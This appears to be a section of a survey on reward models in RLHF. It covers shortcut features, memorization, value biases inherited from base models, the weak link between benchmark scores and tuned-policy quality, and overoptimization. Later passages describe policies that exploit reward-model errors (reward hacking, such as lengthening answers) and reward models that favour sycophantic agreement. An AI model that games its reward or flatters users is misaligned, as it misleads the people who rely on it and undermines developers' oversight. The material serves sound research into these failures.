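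Researchers call a feature that a reward model learns in place of the preference a shortcut. A model can rely on a shortcut and still have high reward accuracy, so researchers need other tests. They can check which features correlate with high scores, change one feature and see whether the score changes, try the model on another dataset, or compare how the model scores a pair with and without that pair in its training data.

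### Which features go with high scores

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used regression to find out what a reward model had learned from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark both conversations in each of 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, are the qualities that the dataset's makers wanted to teach. The other 17, which include eloquence and positive sentiment, are possible shortcuts. The researchers then fitted

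$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

where *r*(*t<sub>i</sub>*) is the score of a conversation, *t<sub>i</sub>*(τ) is 1 if it has feature τ and 0 if not, and α<sub>i</sub> absorbs the effect of the prompt. The coefficient β<sub>τ</sub>, which they call the feature imprint, is the number of points that go with the feature when the other labelled features stay the same.

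Two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, were trained on the same three datasets, and one was also trained on HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model trained without HH-RLHF and 2.09 in the model trained with it, while the imprint of eloquence was 1.40 and 0.81 respectively. Training on HH-RLHF had apparently taught the model to reward harmlessness, as intended, and weakened the eloquence shortcut without removing it.

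The paper also defines alignment resistance, the share of pairs in which the model gives the rejected answer the higher score. This is simply one minus reward accuracy. It was 43% for the first model and 26% for the second. Splitting the pairs by how both models scored them is more informative:

| Order given by the two models | Share of pairs | How often GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label |
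|---|---|---|
| Right before and after training on HH-RLHF | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong before, right after | 26% | 74% |
| Right before, wrong after | 8% | 47% |
| Wrong before and after | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, so the agreement rates cover only the other 27%. Where the reward model disagreed with the label, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too. Revel and colleagues suspect that many of these labels are ambiguous or noisy, which fits the evidence on labelling errors in the previous section. The two models could also share a preference, learned from similar text, that the annotators did not have. Either way, the 26% overstates how much of the annotators' preference the model failed to learn.

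### Changing one feature at a time

A regression can separate the effects of only those features that someone has labeled. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set in which negative answers also have more typos. A reward model that gives lower scores to answers with typos will then appear to penalize negative sentiment, even if sentiment has no effect on its scores.

To measure how sentiment affects a reward model's score, Reber and colleagues have a language model rewrite each answer with the opposite sentiment, then rewrite the result back to the original sentiment. They compare the two rewrites because rewriting changes other things too. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos. Suppose a positive answer with typos scores 5.0, positive sentiment adds 0.5 points and correcting the typos adds 1.0. The negative rewrite scores 5.5, since it loses 0.5 and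 gains 1.0. Compared with the original, positive sentiment appears to lower the score by 0.5. Rewriting the negative version to be positive again gives 6.0, and the difference between the two rewrites, 0.5, is the true effect.

The method works if the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions and those changes affect the score by the same amount whatever the answer's sentiment. It would give a wrong estimate if, for example, typos lowered the score of a cheerful answer more than that of a gloomy one.

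Revel and colleagues tried a simpler version with single rewrites on 1% of HH-RLHF. Reward accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in sentiment significantly predicted new errors. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds of an error rose by 13%.

Neither study shows whether people would have reacted to the edits in the same way. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected human judgments of such edits in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used double rewriting to exaggerate five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 edited pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

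Overall, the reward models favoured the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs. People usually preferred the lists too, so the models conflicted with the majority in only about 15% of these pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the models conflicted with people in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

The reward models were all trained on the Skywork collection of preference data, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer used lists, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. This small imbalance may not explain the whole effect of jargon. Some of the effect could come from the language models that the developers started from. Adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version is rejected reduced how often the reward models disagreed with people, but only from an average of 39.4% to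 32.5%.

### Shortcuts in five strong reward models

Several of these shortcuts persist in newer models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models that score near the top of a leading benchmark, along with an older OpenAssistant model, DeBERTa. Most of the tests use questions with known answers, so the researchers can change an answer's style without changing whether it is correct.

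One test for length bias used three generated answers to each of a set of school maths problems: a correct one of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184 and a padded correct one of about 477. A model with no length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and gave some short wrong answers higher scores than long correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

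All five models penalized hedging. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. The models also favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. In multiple-choice tests, their accuracy depended on where the correct answer appeared in the list.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that each model got right without help, then had the user suggest an answer. The models should always favour a correct suggestion and never a wrong one:

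| Reward model | Favoured a wrong suggestion | Favoured a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

A model can do almost perfectly on correct suggestions by agreeing with the user, as AllenAI-Llama-8B's results show, so a test needs both columns.

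The researchers also tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, they compared its likelihood under one language model with its typical likelihood under nine others, then correlated the result with the reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in size, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. Part of this may reflect answer quality, since some language models write better answers than others and the test doesn't control for that.

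Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining. To find the direction in a reward model's activations that corresponds to padding, for example, they subtract the average activation for concise answers from the average for padded ones. If *p* is that direction, scaled to length one, and *h* is the activation for a new answer, the corrected activation is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

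With α at 1, this removes everything along the direction. It reduced the biases against hedging and for or against length and, in three of the five models, the effect of position. Benchmark accuracy fell by less than a point. In one realistic test, where the models chose the best of 64 answers to each maths problem, the share of correct choices rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the models favoured high confidence when they had the answer right. Full correction raised the correlation between favouring high confidence and being right from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, which was better calibrated to begin with. Sycophancy was even harder to correct, because reducing agreement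 with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or did other damage.

### What reward models memorize

A reward model can also get a training pair right by memorizing it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (*What do Reward Models Memorize?*, 2026) measured memorization on about 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets. Each annotator's pairs appeared in 20 subsets and were absent from the other five, so no model was trained on other choices by the people in its held-out data.

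They then calculated each pair's counterfactual memorization:

$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_w \succ y_l)\mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_w \succ y_l)\mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

Here *p* is the probability that a reward model gives to the annotator's actual choice. The formula averages *p* separately over models that trained on the pair and models that didn't. If these averages are 0.95 and 0.30, memorization is 0.65, and the pair is an exception to the general rules that the models learned. If they are 0.95 and 0.93, memorization is only 0.02, because the models could predict the choice without having seen it. Averages of 0.30 and 0.28 would also give 0.02, so Verhoeven and colleagues analysed both averages as well as the difference.

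Most pairs had high probabilities in both cases, and strongly memorized pairs were rare. To find out what distinguished them, the researchers annotated every answer for 84 features, including length, complexity, emotion, politeness, sycophancy and whether it complied with the request. They added the datasets' own information about annotators, source models and strength of preference. A small neural network then predicted each quantity from this information and the differences between the two answers. The table gives the share of variance it explained on pairs it hadn't trained on.

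| Quantity predicted | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when the pair was in training | 56% | 63% |
| Probability when the pair was held out | 52% | 38% |
| Counterfactual memorization | 39% | 33% |

The features account for about half of the variation in how the reward models handled unseen PRISM pairs. This is an association, so researchers would have to change a feature, as in the editing tests, to show that the models use it.

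One of the best predictors of memorization was how strongly people preferred the chosen answer. Reward models gave higher probabilities to strong preferences than to weak ones on pairs they had trained on, but on held-out pairs in PRISM they barely distinguished the two, except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, arguing that a good reward model would predict obvious preferences without having trained on them and memorize only the difficult cases.

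That conclusion is open to question. The training loss for PRISM took the strength of each preference into account, which could have produced some of the pattern. But strength was also a leading predictor in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term. Strong preferences may also be personal, in which case a model couldn't infer them from other people's choices. Many close pairs probably record no preference, as the repeated scores in PRISM suggest, so a model that memorized them would be memorizing noise.

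The finding on source models is more convincing. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which of the 21 language models had written the two answers. The reward models could recognize a language model's style without being given its name. They gave higher scores to answers from models that people generally liked, which often matched the annotator's choice. When an annotator preferred an answer from a less popular model, the reward models tended to get the pair wrong unless they had trained on it.

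Knowing which model wrote an answer can help predict its quality when the answers come from different models. In RLHF, however, one policy writes all the answers that the reward model compares, so authorship can't distinguish them. The reward models did worse, even in training, on PRISM's later turns, where one model writes both answers. Accuracy on answers from many models may therefore overstate how well a reward model can guide the tuning of a single model.

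Annotators' backgrounds mattered more in Community Alignment, where all the answers come from a single language model. Predictions on held-out data were much worse for people with at most a secondary education. This group did not differ from the others in English proficiency or choice of topics, but nearly all of its members had joined in a second recruitment wave aimed at less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorized a side effect of how the data was collected. But because education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, it remains possible that these annotators preferred different kinds of answers.

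The reward models relied on length and compliance to judge unfamiliar pairs. They predicted people's choices well when the preferred answer was longer and more complex, or complied with the request, but had to memorize pairs in which people chose the simpler answer or a refusal. In PRISM, the most strongly memorized pairs included some whose preferred answer was a single word.

The reward models in this study had only 1 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only a set of added weights, about 2% of the total, which usually reduces memorization. But they made three passes through the data, although accuracy was highest after the first. It then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment, so a developer who stopped earlier would probably see less memorization. The estimates for individual pairs are also noisy because each held-out average comes from only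 five models.

Verhoeven and colleagues ran a reduced version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The model memorized slightly more but did hardly any better on unseen pairs, and the same features mattered. They make no claim about models above 10 billion parameters.

### Values from the base model

A reward model can keep tendencies from its base model, the existing language model that developers train it from, so some of what it scores highly comes from neither the preference nor a pattern in the labels. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabulary as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. The same developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma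 scored "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extended this to ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. It used word lists from psychology for two kinds of value, agency (words such as "success" and "skills") and communion (words such as "love" and "friends"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the differences reversed.

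On average, the ten highest-scoring words included more communion words than agency words in both families, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models (5 communion, 0 agency) than for the Llama-based ones (3.67 communion, 2.33 agency). Christian and colleagues found the same difference between the families in the word probabilities of the original Gemma and Llama models, before reward model training.

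To see whether more preference data would remove the effect, they trained their own reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, with the same data and settings for both. When the models were trained on about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap narrowed at first, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. They also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. There the gap was smaller with more data, and the two models became similar at around 100,000 pairs.

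The 100,000-pair threshold does not hold for all reward models. Those built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the Gemma and Llama ones after training on that many pairs. Another research group's Gemma and Llama reward models still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs. That group's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its values, but Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

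A reward model can score "Freedom" above "Love" without contradicting any label if nobody compared the two. The comparisons don't fully determine the scores of such answers, and these results suggest that the base model helps to determine them. One-word answers to abstract questions are an extreme case, and the base model probably matters less for ordinary answers that resemble the training pairs. Still, two developers who start from different base models could collect identical preferences, train equally well and end up with reward models that push a policy towards different values.

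### Trying another dataset

A reward model that has learned people's preferences should also work on pairs from elsewhere. Le and colleagues tested this with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Their main interest was weak-to-strong training, in which a small reward model labels pairs for a larger one to learn from. It serves as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. For comparison, they also trained the larger models on each dataset's original labels. These are the reward accuracies of Llama-3.1-8B on the helpfulness datasets after training on the original labels:

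| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness part | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Across all the datasets and both model families, reward models were on average 5.2 points less accurate on a dataset when they had been trained on a different one. By Le and colleagues' accuracy figures, the average drop was 8.4 points for helpfulness and only 2.0 for harmlessness. Sometimes the model trained on a different dataset was more accurate. Models trained on RAIL or on HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels correctly predicted 93% to 96% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, while models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself predicted 88% to 89%.

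Replacing the original labels with a small model's labels lowered performance by only another 1.15 points on average. Poor transfer therefore comes mostly from moving between datasets, and better labels of the same kind would not solve it.

These losses can't all be due to shortcuts. A reward model that had learned one group's preferences perfectly would still lose accuracy when tested on a group that wanted something else. HelpSteer3's graded preferences come from people, while UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4. Prompts also differ in length, averaging 565 tokens (words or word fragments) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison changes the prompts, answers and labelling rules at the same time.

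A method called ANCHOR penalizes the reward model when its internal activations move far from those of the base model. It reduced the extra loss due to the small model's labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. When the Llama model learned from a small model's HelpSteer3 labels, ANCHOR raised its accuracy on HH-RLHF from 54.4% to 61.2%. In the same test, it lowered Qwen's accuracy from 59.4% to 56.8%.

ANCHOR may also conflict with the aim of removing inherited values. Staying close to the base model seems to preserve general knowledge that helps on new datasets, but it could also preserve a leaning towards agency or communion. Le and colleagues did not test for this.

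### When the feature is part of the preference

People like some of these features, so a reward model that responds to length or style isn't necessarily wrong. A longer answer may include a step that the shorter one leaves out. Length and level of detail were the most common source of disagreement in the contested pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined, which suggests that many annotators care about them. A reward model that ignored length entirely would miss part of what those annotators wanted.

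This defence depends on whether people respond to the same change in the same way as reward models do. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results support it for lists and contradict it for jargon and vagueness. The evidence on sycophancy is less clear. Their reward models favoured the flattering version about as often as people did but often disagreed with them on individual pairs, so a matching overall rate is not enough to support the defence. However, people chose the flattering version only about half the time, so many of the three-person majorities may have been close to chance, and no model could have predicted those reliably.

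Correctness is a firmer standard for questions that have a right answer. Someone who asks a maths question presumably doesn't want a wrong answer because it is shorter, and most of Fein and colleagues' tests count a bias as an error only when it interferes with choosing the right answer. Poems and personal advice have no such standard. Even when an answer is correct, we can't assume the annotators preferred it, since they may consistently choose false answers that sound confident.

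Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, build a similar distinction into training. They accept that a longer or better formatted answer is harmless if the model would still favour it without the extra length or formatting. For each training pair, they prepare versions of the preferred answer with plainer formatting, less padding or a more neutral tone. During training, they repeatedly measure how far these edits change the model's score difference and how often they reverse its choice. The pair's weight in the loss is

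$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

where *s* grows with both measures. A pair whose score difference barely changes keeps nearly its full weight, however long the preferred answer is.

The method raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reward model from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hardest part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where surface features are a poor guide to quality. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8% to 54.4%. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model scored just 38.5%, because it had not yet learned the shortcuts that the weights were supposed to detect.

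The method still requires someone to judge which features are superficial. If an annotator chose an answer because its layout made the steps easy to follow, the score should change when the layout is removed, but the method would give less weight to this genuine preference. Showing annotators the edited answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, would identify such cases.

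## Whether reward-model tests predict the tuned model's quality

Developers usually pick a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, because tuning a policy with every candidate and comparing the results is slow and expensive. This works only if reward models with higher scores produce better policies. When the question is whether a model has learned human preferences, it also matters whether people prefer the answers the benchmark treats as correct.

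### What counts as a correct answer

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, gives a reward model a prompt with two answers and measures how often the model scores the better one higher. Some pairs come from older benchmarks, and others pair working code with buggy code. Top reward models now score close to perfect. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) adds that the benchmark favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4.

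In benchmarks of this kind, a stronger language model often writes the better answer, so a reward model can succeed by recognizing the stronger model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses GPT-4o to write both answers to most prompts. Every answer comes in concise, detailed and formatted versions. A comparison is hard when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style and easy when the right answer does. In one example about Schrödinger's cat, the wrong answer differs from the right one by a single word, "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A reward model scored the right answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47 and a longer wrong one 4.66.

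*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one right answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Its human-preference part, called PPE-P in earlier sections, comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one.

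| Benchmark | Size | Where the "correct" label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Older benchmarks with hand-checked labels, working and buggy code, appropriate and inappropriate refusals |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, six answers each | Unit tests for code, known solutions for maths, human checks of planted factual errors, refusal rules for safety |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly four answers each | Agreement between two language models for facts, programs for precise instructions, hand-checked majority votes for maths, rubrics and human checks for safety |
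| PPE, human part | 16,038 pairs | One vote by a Chatbot Arena user |
| PPE, checkable part | 2,555 prompts, 32 answers each | Automatic checks from five existing benchmarks |

Only the human part of PPE records ordinary users' choices. The other labels mostly record whether an answer is correct, safe or on topic. Frick and colleagues assume that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer. But Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers often missed errors that were stated confidently, so a reward model that had learned their preferences perfectly would lose points on RM-Bench.

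### Scores in 2026

Recent papers such as *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still use RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and PPE. The best model on RM-Bench in 2024 averaged 70.1% and scored only 46.6% on the hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an average of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters. Style still affects accuracy, though, as a Qwen3-based model from the same series scores 91.9% on the easy comparisons and 70.1% on the hard ones in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

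Scores on RewardBench 2 have risen less. The Skywork model led with 84.1% in Malik and colleagues' results, and the best version of *Skill-RM*, a language-model judge built on Qwen3.5, reached 85.0%. Higher scores can come from an easier test. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) split each prompt into three separate pairs, and several judges scored above 90%.

Judges have almost stopped getting better at matching human votes. The best judge in Frick and colleagues' 2024 results matched 68.6% of the votes in PPE's human part, and the best in Lai and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 69.8%. Because each pair has only one vote, the best possible score is probably well below 100%, so these judges may be closer to it than they appear.

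### Ten reward models with known differences

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts a policy's quality. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the true standard, with the other nine as imperfect stand-ins for it, which gave 90 pairs.

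For each copy, they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here *J* is the average score under the standard, π<sub>0</sub> is the untuned policy, π is the policy optimized with the copy, and π<sup>*</sup> is the policy optimized with the standard. If optimizing with the standard would raise the average score by 2 points and optimizing with the copy raises it by 1.5, the share is 0.75.

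They optimized the policy in two ways. Best-of-N draws N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, changes the weights. The rank correlation between the copies' reward accuracy on RewardBench and the share of gain was 0.753 for best-of-N and 0.610 for PPO, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Copies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

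Tests with more answers per prompt predicted the tuned model's quality slightly better. On newly sampled answers, going from two answers per prompt to five raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO, though both gains are smaller than the reported margins of error. For a fixed total number of answers, adding answers to existing prompts was generally better than adding prompts. But human labels cost money per comparison, and when Wen and colleagues fixed the number of simulated comparisons instead, extra answers per prompt helped only with best-of-N.

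Calibration error hardly predicted the outcome, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO, so a well-calibrated reward model is not necessarily good for tuning.

These correlations are probably higher than they would be for reward models used in practice. The standard was itself a reward model, and all ten reward models tested had the same base model and training pairs, differing only in random label flips, which mostly shrink score differences. Commercial and open reward models also differ in their shortcuts and in what they inherit from their base models, and errors from these sources push a policy in particular directions.

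### Tuned models judged by people

Frick and colleagues replaced the artificial standard with human votes. They had nine well-known reward models score 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the answer it scored highest with a lower-ranked one and tuned the language model on these pairs with DPO. The nine tuned models and three untuned ones then ran on Chatbot Arena for six days and received 12,190 votes in total.

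The best tuned model had an Arena score of 1216, the original model 1178 and the worst tuned model 1172. On the site's scale, the best model's 38-point lead over the original corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine tuned models scored slightly below the original, although the differences were within the margin of error. A reward model's size was a poor guide to the tuned model's score. The worst result came from a reward model with 340 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model did better than the 20-billion-parameter one from the same family.

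Of the measures on human votes, plain reward accuracy predicted these results best. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 language models that wrote the test answers, but the accuracy of that ranking had almost no relation to the outcome. A reward model can learn which language models people like on average without learning to judge individual answers, much like the reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained on PRISM. Accuracy was especially informative when the researchers gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. It then had a correlation of 0.80 with the Arena scores, perhaps because tuning exploits any weakness.

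RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores, which suggests that the benchmark could no longer distinguish between the best reward models. The researchers had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the differences in their scores were small, and the result doesn't show that a very low score would be harmless.

The paper reports an overall correlation of 0.77 for its own benchmark. With only nine reward models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures before picking the best. The test votes, most of the tuning prompts and the final votes also came from Chatbot Arena, so a reward model that had learned Arena users' taste in style would do well at every stage. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations fell slightly for the human-preference part of the benchmark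 but not for the part with checkable answers.

### Best-of-N is easier to predict than reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues compared the two uses on a larger scale. For best-of-N, they drew 16 answers to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B before its preference tuning and used each of 113 reward models to select one. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on seven tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions.

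They then tuned the same language model with PPO, using 17 reward models. Before tuning, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar policies, about as good as one tuned with DPO on the same preference data (average 60.3).

Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse when used to tune a policy. They came from a different line of models than the policy, or their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked poorly for tuning Tulu 3 8B, even though both models descend from the same base model. Changing the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own policy's line instead of downloading the reward model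 itself.

Other attempts to link benchmarks to reinforcement learning have given weak or uncertain results. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of PPO policies, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but they tested only four reward models and the result was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). Ma and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.37 between their personalized benchmark and PPO results, compared with 0.14 or less for two alternatives. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy, and that how easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more.

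### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If a reward model orders all answers correctly, it will always pick the best one, however small the differences are. Reinforcement learning also depends on their size. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each answer, called a logit, which determines how likely it is. Leaving out the KL penalty, tuning changes the logit of answer *y* at the rate

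$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where π(*y*) is the answer's current probability and *r̄* is the policy's average reward. Suppose three answers are equally likely. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 move the logits a hundred times faster than scores of 0.01, 0 and −0.01, although the order is the same.

Rescaling the scores doesn't solve the problem. A reward model may score all the answers that a policy usually writes almost alike, and have its large differences only among answers that the policy almost never writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers drawn from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

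$$\big(\text{reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is therefore ten times longer. The same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another, so no benchmark that ignores the policy can identify the best reward model for each policy.

In an experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback answers and answers from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They also made a version of ArmoRM that ranked answers in the same order but gave them nearly equal scores.

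| Reward used for tuning | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, small differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The true standard | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

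Tuning on a reward that ranked responses in the true order, but with only small differences between their scores, raised the true score more slowly than tuning on less accurate rewards. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models did better than the true reward itself. With longer tuning, the imperfect ones levelled off sooner, and the true score could start to fall. After one pass, the gain in the true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two. The negative correlation is largely due to the experiment's design, because the two perfectly accurate rewards also had the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of reward models could show a different relationship.

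The table may also help explain Malik and colleagues' results. Training on UltraFeedback gave the best accuracy on UltraFeedback answers and the worst on the policy's own answers. A benchmark with answers from many language models could also miss a reward model's low accuracy on the policy's answers.

Low variance can be accurate in a reward model that is supposed to represent people. If annotators split 52 to 48 between two typical answers, the correct difference in score is only 0.08. A reward model that exaggerated the difference to 0.80 would tune the policy faster, but it would predict that 69% of people prefer the first answer.

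Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some ranking errors can also help. In one simulation, the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. If the mediocre answer starts out much more likely than the best one, its logit grows faster, and the policy comes to produce it nearly every time. The best answer is then so rare that switching to it can take arbitrarily long. A reward that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 prevents this, and the policy reaches the best answer sooner. Other errors make little difference, such as those on answers the policy hardly ever produces.

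Shang and colleagues used this to adjust reward accuracy. Their version doesn't count an error if all the rejected answers still score below the policy's average, because tuning is unlikely to make such answers more common. They tuned four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 existing reward models, again with ArmoRM as the standard. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Wen and colleagues found a much stronger correlation, 0.610, for PPO with reward models that differed only in random flips.

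### Overoptimization

Tuning favours answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. As tuning continues, the score can keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking when the policy exploits the reward model's errors. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, and the models' scores diverged for this reason.

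Wen and colleagues work through the mildest case, in which each score is the true score plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed, with variances σ<sub>r</sub>² and σ², the share of an apparent gain that is real is

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

where *a* is the reward accuracy on random pairs. At 90% accuracy, about 90% of the gain is real. At 75% it is half, and at 65% only about a fifth. An answer that seems 3 points better than average to a reward model with 75% accuracy is therefore 1.5 points better in truth. More optimization still helps in this case, just less than it appears to.

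Experiments often turn out worse than they would if a reward model's errors were independent noise. When Wen and colleagues used the reward model without flipped labels as the standard, the true score in best-of-N hardly ever fell as N grew. When they used the model with 15% of its labels flipped, the true score fell for nearly all the copies, including some about as accurate as copies in the first case. Such noise can't produce this decline, so the copies' errors must have favoured particular kinds of high-scoring answers. Frick and colleagues saw the same decline on a coding benchmark, where several reward models chose worse answers when they had more to choose from.

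Tuned models often raise their reward score by writing longer answers. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, this tended to happen when tuning used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal this kind of weakness in a reward model, because the test contains few of the extreme answers that tuning eventually produces.

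Best-of-N limits the damage from reward-model errors because it only chooses among answers sampled from the original policy. Its KL divergence from that policy is about ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 2.5 for 32 answers. Reinforcement learning has no such limit unless developers impose one, and Wen and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty. This may be another reason accuracy predicted PPO's results less well than best-of-N's.

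### A good policy is weak evidence of recovery

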